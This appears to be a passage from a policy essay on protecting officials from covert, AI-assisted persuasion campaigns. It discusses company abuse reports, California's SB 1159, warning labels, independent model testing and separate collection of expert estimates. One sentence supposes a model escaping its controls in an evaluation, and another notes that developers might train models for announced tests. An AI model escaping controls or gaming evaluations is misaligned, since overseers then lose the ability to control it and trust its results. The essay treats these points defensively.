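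The main objection is that these companies have a stake in AI policy. OpenAI reported a covert campaign against data centres, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also found one in favour of them and did not report it. There is no sign that this happened. A company could make its reports more credible by publishing its criteria in advance and reporting every operation that meets them. It could also let independent researchers examine a random sample of the accounts it has banned, including some it chose not to report.

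Regular reports by AI companies would probably miss many careful campaigns. Two hundred letters would be hard to find among the requests of more than a billion AI users, and the companies cannot see what people do with open models. More thorough monitoring would mean searching more private conversations, including those of officials and journalists.

### Checks on the sender

An adviser who receives an unusually good letter from a stranger can take a few minutes to look up the sender's organisation and contact it through its own website, not through the details in the letter. According to Brandt, the Burke Institute's site named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied, so asking UNICEF could have exposed the claim. But nobody seems to have measured how often such checks catch an invented sender, and an adviser could not make them for thousands of letters.

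Some honest people have good reasons to hide their names. An employee who knows that a company rigged a safety test might lose their job for telling a legislator. A rule that officials must ignore anonymous letters would silence that employee, while a well-funded sponsor could still hire a real person to sign its letters. It would be better for officials to read anonymous letters but give the sender's claimed credentials no weight until someone has confirmed them. A journalist or inspector trusted by both the writer and the officials could confirm that the writer works at the company without revealing the writer's name.

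Officials can also ask everyone who sends them policy analysis who paid for it. This helps most with ordinary lobbyists, who have reputations to protect and may face consequences for lying. A covert foreign operation would lie, but a direct lie is easier to expose and punish than silence, and asking takes almost no effort. However, readers may dismiss good research because they dislike whoever funded it.

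### California's Senate Bill 1159

California's new law on AI and public participation addresses one kind of false sender by banning the use of AI to fake a human participant. It also provides that AI systems do not count as "persons" or members of the public under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rule-making. The law's author cited the flood of emails about gas heaters as one reason for it. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed the law, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws signed in 2026 do.

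*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a California bill as making clear that comments at local meetings must come from real people. The bill may change less than that suggests. In June, the California Assembly's privacy committee pointed out that no government agency was treating AI as a person, so the bill's effect was not entirely clear. The committee proposed an amendment at that stage to ban faking a participant, but the section containing the ban, in the text on GovBuddy, sets no penalty of its own.

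The law might cover the letter to the adviser if the adviser worked for a Californian agency and the sender was an invented former student. It would not apply if a real person signed the letter and concealed the client. The law also protects only government bodies, so a sponsor could still write under a false name to a university researcher or an evaluator whose opinion the agency trusts.

Enforcement will be difficult. Agencies may use the detection tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide, but the committee described those tools as covering audio, images and video, and fake public comments are usually text. Weinberg supports the law as a statement of principle however well it is enforced, but accepts that it is hard to tell at scale which comments come from people.

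Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials would have to question people to find out whether they had used AI, or would dismiss an inconvenient request by declaring that AI had sent it. Under California's open-meeting law for local government, people may comment without giving their real names. The groups also worried about researchers who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies. The final law's exemption for ordinary personal use may not cover these researchers.

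These objections matter most when an agency wants to know whether an argument is right. A sound criticism of a draft rule is worth reading even if the agency never learns who sent it. But if the agency wants to report how many residents oppose the rule, it needs to know that they exist. It could privately check whether a random sample of commenters really wrote their comments, and publish only the number who did.

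### Warnings and labels for readers

A short warning can make people harder for AI to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned participants that a language model can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against each person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment received a warning that also revealed which side the model would take.

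Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 percent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 percent. The specific warning had no detectable advantage over the general one. People's overall trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

Warnings may reduce persuasion by less than "about half" on the topics where AI is most persuasive. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effect in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced persuasion by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a quarter of the 8.4 points that opinions moved on average without a warning. This comparison is rough because the two averages may weight the experiments differently.

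The participants were members of the public who knew they were talking to an AI and received the warning just beforehand. A sponsor would not put a warning on a letter, so an office would have to train its staff in advance or use software that attaches a warning to every email. Staff might forget the training before a letter came, or stop noticing the warnings. The experiments did not test whether people remained open to accurate information. If a warning makes advisers discount every argument equally, those who underestimate AI will learn less from a letter that is right.

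Labels that say only that AI wrote a message seem to do much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average.

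The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 1.7 points to an increase of 2.0. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. Older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers found no such difference by education or prior knowledge of the policy, which gives little reason to expect experts to respond more strongly to labels than other people do. However, the label called the model an "expert", which may have made it more reassuring than a plain label. The study also dates from July 2024.

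People who saw the warning learned about a possible motive and missing evidence, while those who saw the label learned only about authorship. That may be why the warning worked better, but the studies can't confirm it because one used conversations and the other used single messages. Asking what a letter leaves out and who would benefit if it were believed would probably help an adviser more than guessing whether a model wrote it, and is just as useful for a lobbyist's letter.

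### Testing the claim

Independent testing is the best protection when there is time for it. The tester needs access to the model or the original data, not just a description of the method. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Publication rules matter because officials gain little from a test whose results they cannot see.

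METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of more than six months' work by one person, so a busy committee would have to choose which few claims deserved that much effort. The assessors also depend on the company for access. A second team with different funders could repeat the most important tests, making it harder for the company, or for a sponsor who had misled one team, to control the result.

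A cheaper safeguard is to publish exactly what was measured. A useful report on a hacking test would give the number of tasks, how many the model failed, what help it received and whether anyone was defending the network. An adviser could then check what is being claimed, what was measured and whether the measurement supports the claim. The number of tasks should be prominent, because the officials and researchers whom Vivalt and Coville studied made fewer mistakes when they saw a study's sample size.

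A company can still publish only its favourable test results, but this would be harder if it had to list its planned tests before running them. If the company in the deceptive version of the adviser's letter had announced 12 tests and then reported eight, the adviser would have known to ask about the other four. However, advance lists might help a developer train its model for those tests, and some details of hacking or weapons tests are too dangerous to publish. In those cases, a trusted outsider could hold the full list and confirm how many results were missing.

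Adversarial review assigns someone to look for flaws in a claim. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is an example. It helps if the reviewer really disagrees. In a 2001 experiment with small groups, psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that an authentic dissenter stimulated more original thinking than someone told to play devil's advocate.

A review achieves nothing if officials can ignore it, as the Bush administration did with its own specialists' doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes. To prevent this, a committee could require every briefing to include the reviewer's strongest objection in the reviewer's own words. Officials may then come to see every claim as equally doubtful, since a skilled reviewer can find fault even with good evidence, so the reviewer should also state how much each fault matters.

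### Collecting expert judgements separately

Some claims, especially forecasts, can't be tested before a decision. A committee then has to rely on experts' judgement, and one persuaded expert can influence all the others. Separate collection limits that influence, in four stages:

1. Each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before hearing from the others.
2. A coordinator finds the median, which is the middle estimate when they are in order.
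3. The experts read one another's reasons without names attached, and discuss them.
4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the coordinator reports both rounds to the committee.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, works in much the same way.

Suppose a committee asks seven experts how likely AI is to cause a certain kind of damage. A safeguard costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 100, so it pays for itself if the chance of damage is above 20 percent. A misleading letter then raises one expert's estimate from 10 percent to 60 percent. In the last row of the table, that expert speaks before the others have written anything down, and each of them moves their estimate a third of the way towards 60 percent.

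| Situation | Estimates (percent) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is persuaded | 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 | 14 | 12 |
| One expert is persuaded, and all write separately | 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 | 21 | 15 |
| The persuaded expert speaks first | 23, 25, 28, 30, 33, 40, 60 | 34 | 30 |

If the experts give separate estimates and the committee takes the median, the letter moves the committee's figure from 12 to 15 percent, and the advice stays the same. The figure would still be 15 percent even if the persuaded expert said 99 percent, because the median depends only on the middle estimate. The mean would cross the 20 percent threshold, and so would the median if the persuaded expert spoke first. The sponsor would have to persuade at least three of the seven experts to push the median of the separate estimates past the threshold.

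Experiments support collecting people's estimates before they compare them. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but the group was no more accurate. But in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that exchanging estimates made groups more accurate when everybody had similar influence. When one person was at the centre, the group moved towards that person's opinion, whether or not it was right. An AI policy committee with one trusted technical adviser is closer to this centralised kind of group.

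The procedure adds perhaps a few days and some administrative work. Its main weakness is that a lone expert who is right also has little effect on the median. An evaluator who has just seen a model escape its controls might be the only person to estimate 60 percent, and a committee that looked only at the median would miss the warning. The third stage exists for this reason, and the committee should ask for the evidence behind any extreme estimate. If the evaluator can show the test result, the others ought to change their minds in the second round.

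Collecting estimates separately also can't correct a mistake that most of the experts already share. If all seven had read the discredited paper on materials scientists, each might independently have given too high an estimate. A sponsor who writes to every expert in a small field could have the same effect. Choosing experts with different employers, specialities and sources of information reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

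### Recording where claims came from

Officials can limit the damage after a false claim has entered a briefing, as the Congressional Research Service did with the materials paper. An office that records the source of every important figure can find the briefings that cited a withdrawn study and tell everyone who received them. This takes little time and works equally well for fraud, lobbying and honest mistakes, but only after someone has discovered the error. Zelizer's briefings on the flawed bill suggest that a correction may not fully undo the effect of the original claim.

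An office might therefore set a rule for evidence that arrives just before a deadline, as the request from the person posing as a former student did. If a new claim would reverse a recommendation in the final two days, a second person could be required to verify it. Otherwise, the office could keep the recommendation and tell the committee about the unverified claim. A real emergency, such as a newly discovered attack on hospitals, would justify an exception, but the adviser would still phone the hospitals or the government's cybersecurity agency before changing the note.
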